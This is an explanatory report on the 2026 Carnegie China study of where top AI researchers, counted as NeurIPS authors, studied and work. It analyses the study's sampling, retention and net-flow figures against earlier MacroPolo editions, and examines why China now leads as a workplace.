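# The 2026 Carnegie China study of where top AI researchers work

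## What did the study find?

In 2025, 40.6% of a sample of leading artificial intelligence (AI) researchers worked in China and 34.2% worked in the United States. Three years earlier, the United States had led by 46.4% to 27.1%. These figures come from the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which Damien Ma and Binyi Yang published on 23 September 2026. Ma and Yang recorded where 10,280 people with papers at the 2025 meeting of a leading machine-learning conference earned their first degrees and where they work now.

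Ma directs Carnegie China, a think tank within the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in Washington. The study is the third in a series begun by MacroPolo, the think tank of the Paulson Institute, which works on US-China relations. MacroPolo published the first Global AI Talent Tracker in 2020, using data from 2019, and later a second edition using data from 2022. Ma was MacroPolo's managing director when the press covered the second edition. MacroPolo closed in 2025, and Ma and Yang continued the series at Carnegie China as "AI Talent v3.0", using the same conference and general method but a much larger sample.

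### Who counts as a top researcher

The conference is NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), a yearly meeting on machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Researchers submit papers, other researchers review them, and the organisers accept a minority. The acceptance rate was 21.6% in 2019 and 25.6% in 2022, according to MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023). In this field, a paper at such a conference counts about as much as an article in a good journal does in other fields.

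No register of the world's best AI researchers exists, so the study counts anyone who wrote or co-wrote a paper accepted by NeurIPS as a "top" or "elite" researcher, with no further requirement. Ma and Yang argue that using a single conference makes the years comparable, and that its authors are the people most likely to take the technology to new frontiers. It also lets them extend a series that goes back to 2019. They call these researchers the "Navy Seals" of the field, while MacroPolo described the same group as roughly the top 20% of AI researchers. That percentage appears to be the conference's acceptance rate for papers applied to people, so it should be read loosely. NeurIPS accepted 1,428 papers in 2019, 2,671 in 2022 and 5,823 in 2025, so the label now covers far more people than it did in the first edition.

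In the study, a researcher's origin is the country of their undergraduate degree, which can differ from their country of birth or citizenship. Kaiming He, who helped invent a network design that most generative AI systems now draw on, counts as a researcher of Chinese origin working in the United States. He studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing, took a doctorate in Hong Kong, worked at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing and now has a tenured post at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese summary of an article that Ma wrote for the Washington Post. Fei-Fei Li grew up in Sichuan but took her first degree at Princeton, so her origin is American under the study's definition.

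A researcher's place of work is the country of the institution where they work or study at the time of the count. Including students affects the results because many NeurIPS authors are still working towards a doctorate. For example, a graduate of a Korean university in the third year of a doctorate at Stanford counts as working in the United States.

The retention rate is the share of researchers from a country who now work there. If ten NeurIPS authors took their first degrees in a country and seven of them work there today, its retention rate is 70%. People who left and came back count the same as people who never left. A Chinese graduate would count as retained after a career like that of Yang Zhilin, the chief executive of Moonshot AI, who went to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh for a doctorate and then returned to China to start the company.

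Net flow is inflow minus outflow. Inflow is the number of researchers who work in a country but originated elsewhere, and outflow is the number who originated there but work elsewhere. In the 2025 sample, the United States had an inflow of 2,300 and an outflow of 155, for a net flow of +2,145. Despite the name, net flow reflects where researchers work regardless of when they moved, so someone who moved to California in 1998 counts the same as someone who arrived last year. Ma and Yang write that the United States "saw a net gain of +2,145 researchers in 2025", which a reader could easily mistake for one year's migration.

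### The figures for 2022 and 2025

The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* gives the 2022 place-of-work shares below. Herald Economy's *최상위 AI 인재들, 미국보다 중국 많이 선택…한국 4위* (2026), a Korean newspaper report, gives the other decimal figures and many of the study's exact counts.

| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Place of work: China | 27.1% | 40.6% |
| Place of work: United States | 46.4% | 34.2% |
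| Origin: China | 46.3% | 57.4% |
| Origin: United States | 19.8% | 13.3% |
| Retention rate of Chinese-origin researchers | 57% | 69% |

The share of sampled researchers working in China rose by 13.5 percentage points and the share working in the United States fell by 12.2, while the rest of the world kept about a quarter of the sample in both years. NeurIPS was growing fast, accepting 2.2 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2022, so these changes don't mean that an eighth of the field moved from the United States to China. If the number of authors per paper stayed about the same, and if the samples resemble the conferences they came from, the number of NeurIPS authors working in the United States grew by roughly 60% over the three years, and the number working in China more than tripled. This calculation is rough, but only a very large error would turn the American increase into a decrease.

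The United States has the largest net gain of researchers of any country, and China has the largest net loss, with a net flow of −1,729 in 2025. Most headlines left out this part of the result. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) and *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (The News International, 2026) both led with China overtaking the United States and mentioned further down that the United States still attracts talent from abroad. The summary on 凤凰网 presented China's rising retention as the real turning point and omitted its net loss.

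The number of researchers working in a country equals the number who took their first degree there plus the net number who moved in. In 2025 that was 5,903 − 1,729 = 4,174 for China and 1,369 + 2,145 = 3,514 for the United States. China has the most despite its net loss of researchers because so many took their first degree there. The United States comes fairly close, with less than a quarter as many graduates of its own, because almost two-thirds of the researchers who work there took their first degree in another country.

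In 2025, China kept 69% of its graduates who publish at NeurIPS, a large rise in three years, but the United States still kept a much larger share of its own, at 89%.

### The earlier editions

In 2019, before the tracker had a name, MacroPolo published *China’s AI Talent Base Is Growing, and then Leaving*, an analysis of NeurIPS authors by Joy Dantong Ma. It estimated that the number of authors with a first degree from China grew from about 100 in 2009 to nearly 1,000 a decade later, when they made up about a quarter of the total. Roughly three-quarters of the Chinese-educated authors from those ten years were working outside China, and 85% of those who had left were in the United States. The estimates came from a sample, and the one for researchers abroad had a margin of error of 19% either way, but even the low end put a majority outside the country. At the time, people saw this as a Chinese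 failure. MIT Technology Review's *China’s path to AI domination has a problem* (2019) called the problem "brain drain" and suggested that China's spending on AI might not be enough to secure long-term leadership.

The first edition of the tracker itself came out in June 2020. Matt Sheehan and Ishan Banerjee compiled it from the 2019 conference, tracing 675 researchers from first degree to current job, according to *Mapping AI's Talent Pipeline* in the newsletter The Batch. According to MacroPolo's *America’s Got AI Talent* (2020), American institutions had nearly 60% of the researchers, Chinese institutions 10.6% and European ones 10.2%. Just under a third of the researchers came from China, already more than from any other country, though 34% of this group were in China and about 56% in the United States. Of the Chinese-origin researchers who had finished graduate school in the United States,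 88% had stayed.

In 2020 the tracker indicated that the United States had a large lead and that much of it depended on foreign researchers. Paulson Institute's *New report assesses the global balance and flow of top AI talent* attributed the country's "huge advantage" to its ability to attract and keep people. Washington was then considering proposals to restrict visas for Chinese students in science and engineering, and MacroPolo used the data to estimate the effect of an extreme version. If every researcher of Chinese origin had to leave the United States and went back to China, America would lose 29% of its top researchers and its lead over China would shrink by two-thirds. This was closer to an upper bound than to a forecast, because it assumed that none of them would move to a third country. By 2026 the American lead had disappeared, although no expulsion on that scale had taken place.

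Newspapers covered the edition with 2022 data in March 2024. MacroPolo reported that the share of top AI researchers who came from China had risen from 29% in 2019 to 47% in 2022. Researchers had also become less mobile, with 42% working outside their country of origin, down 13 percentage points from 2019. More of them still worked in the United States than in any other country. Among those working there, researchers of Chinese origin now outnumbered those of American origin, 38% to 37%.

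WRAL TechWire's *In One Key Artificial Intelligence Metric, China Pulls Ahead of the U.S.*, a New York Times story from March 2024 about that edition, led with the number of researchers China was educating. It concerned where researchers had taken their first degrees, whereas the similar headlines of September 2026 concerned where they worked. Sheehan, who had by then moved to the Carnegie Endowment, told the newspaper that the data seemed to show that America was still attractive, and credited its lead in AI to the talent it drew from abroad, "but especially China". MIT Technology Review's *Four things you need to know about China’s AI talent pool* (2024) also judged that the United States still attracted by far the most researchers, with China catching up. It described researchers' growing readiness to work in their home countries as perhaps the biggest change in the data. The figures for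 2025 support that emphasis, as the share of Chinese-origin researchers working in China rose from 34% in the first edition to 57% in the second and 69% in the third.

The 2022 figures that accompany the new study differ slightly from those in the 2024 coverage. The New York Times gave the American share of workplaces as about 42%, while Carnegie China now gives it as 46.4%. China's share has barely changed (28% then, 27.1% now), and neither have the two main shares by origin. South Korea's share by origin is now 4.8%, compared with 2% in *AI-led US Falls Behind China in Talent Competition*, a March 2024 report in The Asia Business Daily. China overtakes the United States on either baseline, but whether the American decline has slowed depends on which 2022 figure is used. On the figures first published, the United States lost about 17 points between 2019 and 2022 and 8 in the next three years.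 On Carnegie China's figures, the decline was nearly steady, at about 13 points and then 12.

The Carnegie China study is not the page called *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, labelled "Version 3.0", that is now at MacroPolo's old archive address. That site's front page, *Mapping AI's Global Landscape*, describes an independent research platform, and MacroPolo said in its closing notice that no new work would appear on the archived site. On the newer page, China keeps a small and shrinking fraction of its graduates, which contradicts both Ma and Yang's results and MacroPolo's own editions.

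## How were the researchers chosen and counted?

Ma and Yang listed everyone who wrote a paper that NeurIPS accepted in 2025 and kept those whose education and career they could trace. According to the Carnegie Endowment study, the 5,823 papers had 25,677 authors. The study's percentages are based on 10,280 of those authors, or 40%.

### From papers to people

The starting list seems to cover more than the main part of the conference. KrASIA reported that NeurIPS accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions, 533 fewer papers than Ma and Yang counted. The difference probably comes from the conference's smaller tracks, such as the one for papers that present new datasets.

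The study counts people rather than papers, so someone who led five papers has the same weight as someone whose name comes seventh on one. The count doesn't measure whether either of them helps build the most advanced AI systems.

The career histories come from OpenReview, the website through which researchers submit papers to NeurIPS. Users list their own degrees and jobs in their profiles. Conferences use the profiles mainly to prevent conflicts of interest, such as a researcher reviewing a close colleague's paper. Because this depends mostly on recent jobs, a researcher has little reason to enter a bachelor's degree from 1998. Stan reported that Ma and Yang used AI coding tools to help process the histories and that people checked the results.

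Such gaps explain why the study covers only 40% of the authors. According to Herald Economy, Ma and Yang included only the 10,280 authors whose undergraduate and graduate histories they could establish. They left out the other 15,397, so the sample is not random. Read literally, the rule also excludes anyone who never went to graduate school, including undergraduates with a NeurIPS paper.

The software could assign a profile entry to the wrong country. There is a Northeastern University in Boston and another in Shenyang, and "Microsoft" could mean an office in Redmond or in Beijing. Neither the study's main text nor the press coverage gives an error rate or the number of histories that people checked. Random mistakes would largely cancel out, because they would go in both directions. For errors alone to explain China's lead of 660 people, the software would have had to wrongly move a net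 330 people from the United States to China, about 8% of everyone it placed in China. Anyone checking a few hundred records should have noticed errors that frequent and one-sided.

### Testing the definitions on real careers

In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025), Sheehan and Zhuang call the country of a researcher's first degree a rough proxy for origin. It works for most people because they go to university in the country where they grew up, but it fails for those who go abroad at eighteen.

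The study would count a Chinese citizen who takes a first degree at Princeton and then joins a company in Beijing as an American-origin researcher who has left the United States. The move would count toward both the American outflow of 155 and the Chinese inflow of 118, although most people would call it a return home. MacroPolo (2019), an early analysis in the series, might have classified the same person differently because it also considered where researchers had gone to high school, when that was known.

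Cases like this hardly affect the national totals, but they can change what the smallest groups represent. Ma and Yang report 30 Chinese-origin researchers in the United States for every American-origin researcher in China. The first group has about 1,250 people, so the second must have only about 42, some of whom are probably Chinese citizens who went to college in America. The ratio, like net flow, is based only on first degrees and current workplaces. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) described it as one researcher in China having "made the opposite journey" for every 30 Chinese researchers in the United States, which a reader would naturally take to mean Americans moving to China.

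How a researcher is classified also depends on when they are counted. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI would count as retained today, but would have counted as working in the United States when he was a doctoral student in Pittsburgh. China's retention rate alone therefore doesn't show whether a rise came from fewer departures, more returns, or both.

Ma and Yang give no rule in their main text for counting researchers who have second jobs or work at a company's foreign branch, but they refer readers to a methodology note for details. Kaiming He, for example, has posts at both MIT and Google DeepMind, as 凤凰网 noted. DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so a rule that split researchers between employers and located each employer by its headquarters would count him partly in Britain. Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing raises a similar problem because the parent company is American.

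The study also has no rule for Hong Kong, which matters more because several of the city's universities have strong machine-learning groups. Herald Economy's list of workplaces ends with Singapore, at 271 people, and doesn't include Hong Kong. Either the study treats Hong Kong as part of China or fewer than 271 of the researchers work there. If the Chinese total includes Hong Kong, removing the city would erase China's lead over the United States only if it supplied at least 660 people, nearly a sixth of that total. The choice could have a larger effect on the figures for movement between countries. Many graduates of mainland universities study for doctorates in Hong Kong, and all of them would count as having left China if the study treated the city separately.

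### How much could the missing authors matter?

Ma and Yang give no margins of error in their main text. The estimates that follow are independent calculations from their published counts.

If the 10,280 people were a random sample, the standard error, which is the typical distance between a sample's figure and the true one, would be about half a percentage point for each country's share and about 0.9 points for China's 6.4-point lead. A lead of that size would almost never appear by chance if the two countries' true shares were equal.

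Estimates for smaller groups are much less certain. Ma and Yang report that the ratio of Chinese-origin researchers in the United States to American-origin researchers in China fell from 46 to 1 in 2022 to 30 to 1 in 2025. The 2022 sample had about 460 people in the first group, so it had about ten in the second. A different random draw could easily have included seven or thirteen, making the ratio 66 to 1 or 36 to 1, so the apparent narrowing since 2022 may be only noise.

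These margins cover only random sampling error. They don't cover selection bias, which arises if people with complete profiles differ from people without them, and which a larger sample doesn't reduce. For example, if Chinese institutions are better at getting their researchers to fill in the form, the study will overstate China's share.

Among the authors Ma and Yang traced, 40.6% work in China and 34.2% in the United States, a Chinese lead of 660 people. To draw level across all 25,677 authors, the United States would need to lead by 660, or about 4.3 percentage points, among the 15,397 they did not trace. If the rest of the world had the same share in both groups, about 39.5% of the untraced authors would then work in the United States and 35.3% in China.

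The same condition looks less demanding as a completion rate. The countries would be level if 43.5% of authors in China and 36.6% of authors in the United States had complete histories, so authors in China would need to be about 1.2 times as likely to have filled in the whole form. The same calculation gives very different thresholds for other findings.

| Finding | Figures | Difference in completeness that would cancel it |
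|---|---|---|
| More researchers work in China than in the United States | 4,174 and 3,514 | Authors in China 1.2 times as likely to have complete histories as authors in the United States |
| China's retention rate has risen | 57% to 69% | Chinese graduates in China 1.7 times as likely as Chinese graduates abroad |
| China has gained on the United States as a workplace since 2022 | From 19 points behind to 6 ahead | Authors in China 2.0 times as likely as authors in the United States |
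| More researchers come from China than from the United States | 5,903 and 1,369 | Chinese graduates 4.3 times as likely as American graduates |

The two findings about change assume that the 2022 figures are accurate. If they are, the way the researchers were selected could plausibly explain China's narrow lead over the United States. But the selection would have to be extremely skewed to explain China's gains since 2022, and it could hardly explain China's lead as a country of origin.

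The completeness of researchers' profiles probably differs somewhat between countries. A second-year doctoral student has a short history and a recent first degree, so the profile takes a minute to complete. A senior researcher at a company may have last updated the education section a decade ago, if at all. If authors in the United States are older on average, or more often work in industry, the study undercounts them. The apparent exclusion of undergraduates could instead lead it to undercount authors in China, if Chinese universities have more undergraduate authors than American ones. Ma and Yang's main text does not break down completeness by country, age or type of employer, so readers cannot check for these effects there.

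Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025) took the affiliations from every accepted paper, so missing profiles did not affect their count. KrASIA reported that their ranking put Google second and the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences fourth. In Carnegie China's ranking, Google came seventh and the university was not in the top ten. Some disagreement is normal, because the two rankings may weight authors differently and an author can list several institutions. Still, Google's lower rank in the Carnegie China study is what one would expect if company researchers often have incomplete profiles. The university's lower rank suggests that not every omission favours China.

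Origin is harder to check than workplace, because papers list where their authors work but not where they studied. The Economist separately counted authors at the 2025 conference and found that 51% had started out in China, according to 凤凰网, compared with 57.4% in Carnegie China's sample. China is the largest source of researchers on either figure. But the six-point difference is about as large as China's widely reported lead over the United States as a place where researchers work, which suggests that choices of method can change such figures by as much as that lead.

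### Are the 2025 figures comparable with those for 2022?

Ma and Yang kept the conference and the definition of origin from the earlier editions but changed how they chose the sample. They describe the 2022 sample as random and much smaller. According to Herald Economy, 1,460 graduates of Chinese universities made up 46.3% of it, which implies a total of about 3,150 people. Paper Digest's *NeurIPS 2022 Highlights* (2022) put the number of authors that year at about 9,900, so the sample covered nearly a third of them, not far below the 40% covered in 2025.

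More importantly, a blank OpenReview profile apparently excluded people from the 2025 figures but may not have excluded them from MacroPolo's 2022 figures. With a random sample, analysts can search personal websites, university pages and old CVs for each person's first degree, and MacroPolo may have done this. Some people in the 2022 sample must still have been untraceable, but it is unclear how many there were or whether they were concentrated in one country.

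The random error in the 2022 shares is a little under one percentage point, which is larger than in the 2025 shares. It would be larger still if MacroPolo drew papers at random and then included all their authors, because coauthors often work in the same country. Even a standard error of two points would be small compared with China's 13.5-point gain.

The change of method could have exaggerated that gain but is unlikely to have produced it. For the method alone to explain it, authors in China would need to have been twice as likely as authors in the United States to have complete histories. China's share of workplaces had also more than doubled between 2019 and 2022, before Ma and Yang introduced the new method.

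The 2022 and 2025 data also appear to cover slightly different sets of papers. MacroPolo's 2022 edition used 2,671 accepted papers, while the NeurIPS (2022) fact sheet lists 2,905 in total. MacroPolo seems to have used only the main track, whereas Ma and Yang's 2025 total is larger than the main track alone. The additional papers make up about 9% of the 2025 list, so even if China's share among their authors were 20 points higher than among the rest, including them would raise its overall share by less than two points.

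Counting authors instead of papers also changes each country's estimated growth. Between 2022 and 2025 the number of authors rose about 2.6 times, faster than the number of papers, because the conference had more distinct authors per paper. If the published shares apply to all authors, the number working in the United States rose from about 4,600 to 8,800, and the number working in China from about 2,700 to 10,400. These estimates are subject to the same doubts as the samples.

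The mismatch between Carnegie China's 2022 figures and MacroPolo's originals also affects one of the study's main claims, because the two versions show changes in opposite directions. Ma and Yang report that the share of researchers working in the United States who had a first degree from China rose by 4 percentage points, and they treat this as a sign that America remains a magnet for Chinese talent. Their counts imply a rise from about 32% in 2022 to 36%. But MacroPolo's original figure for 2022 was 38%, which would mean the share fell by about 2 points.

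Ma and Yang may have had good reasons to revise the older data, such as corrected records or a different way of weighting authors, but their main text doesn't explain the revision. Applying the new method to the 2022 authors could test the comparison. If their OpenReview profiles produced roughly the same shares, 46% for the United States and 27% for China, the change of method could not account for much of the shift. If China's share came out well above 27%, part of its gain since 2022 would come from the change of method.

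## Did China overtake by training more researchers or by keeping more of them?

China did both, almost equally. The share of NeurIPS authors who work in China rose by 13.5 percentage points between 2022 and 2025. About 7 of those points came from growth in the share of authors with a first degree from China, about 6 from a larger fraction of those graduates working there, and almost none from foreigners. If only one of the two main changes had happened, the United States would probably still be ahead.

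### China's gain

Top AI researchers who work in China took their first degrees either there or in another country. The share of top researchers working in China therefore equals the share who took their first degrees there multiplied by China's retention rate, plus the share who came from other countries. Herald Economy gives the share with Chinese first degrees and the retention rate to one decimal place for both years.

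| | Share of origins | Retention rate | Origins × retention | Inflow | Share of workplaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 46.3% | 56.6% | 26.2% | 0.9 points | 27.1% |
| 2025 | 57.4% | 68.7% | 39.4% | 1.1 points | 40.6% |

The 2025 inflow is 118 researchers, or 1.1% of the sample. The 2022 inflow is the published share of workplaces minus the share of origins multiplied by the retention rate. The 2025 row is off by 0.1 percentage points because of rounding.

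One can divide the gain between the two factors by changing each in turn and holding the other at its average for the two years. China's share of origins rose by 11.1 points and its retention rate averaged 62.7%, so the additional graduates account for 7.0 points of the gain. The retention rate rose by 12.1 points and the share of origins averaged 51.9%, so higher retention accounts for 6.3 points. Inflow accounts for the remaining quarter of a point.

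The averages avoid an arbitrary choice between holding retention at its 2022 level and holding it at its 2025 level. The additional graduates would account for 6.3 points using the 2022 level and 7.6 using the 2025 level, and either result is close to an even split.

China's share of workplaces has risen by 30 points since MacroPolo's first edition, which used the 2019 conference. By the same calculation, each factor again accounts for about half of the rise, or 15 points.

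The result for 2022 to 2025 depends on Carnegie China's origin figure. If the true share of origins in 2025 was 51%, as The Economist found, additional graduates contributed only about 3 points and higher retention about 6. This calculation compares one organisation's 2025 figure with another's for 2022, so some of the difference may come from method. The retention estimate is better supported, because *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, a report on The Economist's data in the London newspaper City AM, also put that rate at nearly 70%.

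### The American decline

Splitting the 12.2-point American fall in a similar way requires the 2022 retention rate of American-trained researchers, which neither the study's main text nor the press coverage gives. MacroPolo (2020) found that one in ten of these researchers worked outside the United States in 2019, and the figure was 11.3% in 2025, so the table uses an assumed 10% for 2022. The row for other countries is the remainder.

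| Origin of researchers working in the United States | Share of all researchers, 2022 | Share of all researchers, 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | about 17.8% | 11.8% | −6.0 points |
| China | 14.7% | 12.2% | −2.5 points |
| Other countries | about 13.9% | 10.2% | −3.7 points |
| Total | 46.4% | 34.2% | −12.2 points |

American-trained researchers account for about half of the fall. They were almost as likely to work in the United States as before, but they made up a smaller share of the conference. Their part of the fall would be about 5 points if their retention rate in 2022 was 85% instead of 90%, and about 7 points if it was 95%.

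Chinese-trained researchers account for only 2.5 points of the fall in the US share because two large changes partly offset each other. The fraction of them working in the United States dropped from 31.8% to 21.2%, which alone would have lowered the US share by about 5.5 points. But many more of them were at the conference, which raised it by about 3 points. American institutions therefore also benefited from the growth of Chinese universities.

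The older version of the 2022 data gives a different split. MacroPolo originally reported that researchers of American and Chinese origin together made up 75% of those at American institutions. On those figures, the share of researchers working at American institutions fell by only about 8 points. American-trained and Chinese-trained researchers each account for just under 4 points of that fall, and researchers from other countries for almost none. The smaller share of American-trained researchers explains part of the fall in both versions, but it is unclear whether the United States lost much ground among researchers from other countries.

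With both countries split up in this way, it is possible to estimate what would have happened if only one thing had changed.

| | Works in China | Works in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Actual result, 2025 | 40.6% | 34.2% |
| Origins as in 2025, but Chinese graduates as likely to work in each country as in 2022 | 33.6% | 40.3% |
| Origins as in 2022, but each group as likely to work in each country as in 2025 | 33.3% | 39.2% |

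If China had only trained more researchers, or only kept more of them, the United States would still lead by about six points. Either change alone would have closed most of the 19-point gap of 2022, but China needed both to overtake.

These scenarios are simple arithmetic and don't account for how one change could have influenced the other. For example, if more Chinese graduates had gone to American universities, some would have taken places that went to people from India or Iran, so the American total would have grown by less than the number of extra Chinese graduates.

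### Smaller share, larger number

The United States had far more NeurIPS authors in 2025 than in 2022, even though its share fell. If the shares in the Carnegie Endowment study apply to all authors, the number working there rose by roughly 90%, from about 4,600 to 8,800.

The number of authors working in the United States rose in every group. By the same method, the number of American-trained authors rose from about 1,800 to 3,000, Chinese-trained authors from 1,500 to 3,100, and authors from other countries from 1,400 to 2,600.

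Paper Digest's total of about 9,900 authors for 2022, on which these estimates rest, could be somewhat too low, because lists of authors usually identify people by name and two researchers called Wei Zhang may count as one. But the error can't be large enough to matter here. Voxel51's *NeurIPS 2023 and the State of AI Research* (2023), an analysis by an AI software company, found an average of 4.66 authors per paper in 2022. With 2,905 accepted papers, the conference had at most about 13,500 different authors, even if nobody wrote more than one paper. If 46.4% of them worked in the United States, that would be about 6,300 people, still well below the estimate for 2025.

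The 2025 estimate has a wide margin of error too. But the American number would have stayed at 4,600 only if the true American share in 2025 were 18%, about half of what Carnegie China found. None of the problems with incomplete profiles seems able to cause an error that large.

The United States' share fell because the rest of the conference grew faster. The 2025 conference had nearly 16,000 more authors than the 2022 one. About 49% of that increase was in China, 27% in the United States and 24% elsewhere. The United States had 46% of authors in 2022, so getting only 27% of the increase lowered its overall share, even though it gained thousands of people.

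The same thing has happened with research papers. According to *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025), the number of American AI publications rose by 7.18% in 2025. But the combined share of the United States and the other large producers outside China had dropped from 54.32% in 2021 to 45.64%, while China's share reached 35.91%.

### Why "overtook" does not mean "moved"

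Nothing in the study suggests that enough authors left the United States for departures alone to explain the American decline. About 3,100 would have had to leave, equal to two-thirds of everyone who published from there in 2022.

At least 61% of the 2025 authors had no paper at the 2022 conference. Even if all 9,900 authors from 2022 had published again in 2025, they would have made up only 39% of the list. Many of the newcomers are presumably students who had not yet started research in 2022.

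These newcomers can raise the retention rate even if no existing author moves. The number of Chinese-trained authors grew by about 10,000 over the three years, and the number working in China grew by about 7,500. If all the authors from 2022 had kept publishing and stayed where they were, and 74% of the additional Chinese-trained authors had worked in China, the retention rate would still have risen from 57% to 69%.

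*The returnees* (Liu, 2026) reported that a growing number of AI researchers were returning to China. City AM's figures imply that roughly a tenth or more of the Chinese-trained researchers studied abroad and came back, since about three-fifths went on to further study in China but nearly 70% now work there. For the whole conference, that would be about 1,500 people. They returned from Britain, Singapore and other places as well as the United States, some of them long before 2022.

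Each researcher who returns to China from the United States lowers the American count by one and raises the Chinese count by one, which shifts the gap by two in China's favor. A few hundred returns since 2022 could account for a noticeable part of China's narrow lead, but not for the 26-point swing between the two countries. Meanwhile, the number of Chinese-trained authors in the United States roughly doubled. In late 2025, Sheehan and Zhuang examined whether top Chinese researchers had stayed in the United States and concluded that American strength in AI was enduring and "built on Chinese talent".

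### The growth of Chinese training

China's share of top AI researchers by origin depends on a very large university system. China awarded about 1.7 million bachelor's degrees in science and engineering in 2020, compared with 500,000 in the United States, according to *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国* (2026), ifeng's summary of Ma's Washington Post article. City AM reported that about 40% of Chinese students study science, technology, engineering or mathematics, roughly double the proportion in Western countries.

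In 2020, China produced 3.4 science and engineering graduates for every one in the United States. Among NeurIPS authors, the ratio of Chinese-trained to American-trained researchers was 2.3 in 2022 and 4.3 in 2025. By this comparison, an American science or engineering graduate was more likely than a Chinese one to become a NeurIPS author in 2022, but less likely in 2025. The comparison is loose because the graduate figures cover only 2020, while NeurIPS authors graduated over several decades.

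The size of China's university system can explain why China has more authors than the United States, but probably not why the ratio nearly doubled in three years, because degree totals rarely change that fast. More likely, a growing fraction of Chinese science graduates went into machine learning and sent their work to NeurIPS. Uneven gaps in OpenReview profiles could also have contributed.

New AI degrees came too late to have contributed much to this. China's education ministry approved the first 35 undergraduate AI programmes in 2019, and several hundred universities have since added one. Students who entered the first programmes that autumn would normally have graduated in 2023, only about two years before the 2025 conference. Most Chinese-trained authors in the 2025 sample must therefore have studied computer science, mathematics, automation or another established subject. The AI programmes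 could have a larger effect on later conferences.

NeurIPS authors come disproportionately from a few universities. Nine of the ten most common undergraduate universities among authors at the 2025 conference were Chinese, according to ifeng's summary of a count by The Economist. Tsinghua supplied 4% of authors and MIT 1%. Combined with Carnegie China's figures, this means Tsinghua trained almost a third as many NeurIPS authors as all American universities together.

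Research has also spread to more Chinese institutions. In 2022 Tsinghua and Peking University were the only Chinese institutions in the study's top ten by number of authors. By 2025 they held the first two places, and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, the University of Science and Technology of China and Zhejiang University had entered the top ten, Herald Economy reported. Many authors at these five universities are still students. Nearly half of AI researchers in China are in education, compared with about 30% in the West, according to City AM.

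This makes the line between training and keeping researchers less clear than the calculation suggests. When a Chinese university adds a doctoral place in machine learning and a local graduate takes it, that student can become a NeurIPS author of Chinese origin who works in China. This raises both China's share of authors by origin and its retention rate, even if the student would never have gone abroad and hasn't yet chosen where to take a first job.

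## Why are more Chinese graduates staying in China?

Among NeurIPS authors who took their first degree in China, 56.6% worked there in 2022 and 68.7% in 2025. Ma and Yang suggest two likely reasons. China's booming AI industry has made it easier for graduates to find jobs at home, and tighter visa rules have made it harder for them to go to the United States, especially for graduate study in science and engineering. Ma and Yang tested neither explanation in the Carnegie Endowment study, which collected data on degrees and workplaces but not on job offers, salaries or visa applications.

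| Where Chinese-trained researchers work | 2022 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 56.6% | 68.7% | +12.1 points |
| United States | 31.8% | 21.2% | −10.6 points |
| Other countries | 11.6% | 10.1% | −1.5 points |

The share of Chinese graduates working outside China and the United States barely changed, as would be expected if both better jobs in China and American visa rules were responsible. Better jobs alone should have lowered that share by drawing people away from countries such as Britain and Singapore as well as from America. Visa rules alone should have raised it, because some of the people kept out of America would have gone to those countries instead.

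### Jobs and pay in China

Ma called China's AI industry "formidable", naming DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, and said pay there was now "pretty comparable" to Silicon Valley's, according to The News International. The article gives no salary figures. In early 2025 DeepSeek advertised research jobs at up to 110,000 yuan a month with 14 monthly payments a year, or about $210,000 annually. An experienced researcher at a leading American lab could earn several times as much, including shares. The difference was smaller for new PhD graduates, and Hangzhou, where DeepSeek is based, is much cheaper to live in than San Francisco.

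A large part of what a start-up can offer comes on top of salary. AI companies commonly give engineers shares, or options to buy them at a fixed price, in instalments over several years. Engineers who leave early lose the remaining instalments, so they have the most reason to stay when the company's value is rising.

At the end of 2025, Moonshot raised money at a valuation of $4.3 billion, and its chief executive, Yang Zhilin, told staff that average incentive pay would double in 2026. He also said the company would buy back more of their options, which lets employees cash some in without waiting for a stock-market listing. By the summer of 2026, investors valued Moonshot at $35 billion and it had applied to list in Hong Kong, according to ifeng's summary of a Bloomberg article. Leaving aside the new shares issued in between, a grant from the end of 2025 would have gained about eightfold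 on paper. That is a strong reason to stay, but nearly all of the gain came after the 2025 conference.

DeepSeek and Moonshot, the start-ups that now feature in most accounts of the change, were also founded too late to explain most of it. Both date from 2023, and China's retention rate had already risen from 34% in 2019 to 57% in 2022, a larger increase than the one that followed. The 2019 figure is based on only about 200 Chinese-trained researchers, so its margin of error is roughly seven percentage points either way, but the rise was more than three times that. Older employers such as Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and the universities were already hiring, and the pandemic made it hard to leave.

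Yang is the usual example of a researcher who chose China over Silicon Valley. According to ifeng, when Yang's doctoral supervisor told an Apple executive that Yang was going back to China, the executive replied that a job in Apple's Beijing office would also be fine. But Yang finished the doctorate in 2019 and would have counted as working in China in both 2022 and 2025. The example shows that China could attract such researchers before the recent boom, but it can't help explain the rise since 2022.

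Much of the recent reporting is about founders. CNA's *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026), a commentary by a Financial Times writer, argued that more Chinese entrepreneurs now see better opportunities at home than in Silicon Valley. Local governments also compete for founders. According to ifeng, Shenzhen offers eligible founders who return from abroad up to 1 million yuan (about $150,000), and Beijing's Yizhuang district offers housing, office space and capital.

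Guo Yichen, one of the founders in that article, studied statistics at Berkeley. Guo moved to Singapore three years ago to start a company, CapGo, and spends half the time in Beijing. Guo said that investors in China give a background like this more weight than investors in Silicon Valley would. But moves by people like Guo, whose first degree is American, don't affect China's retention rate.

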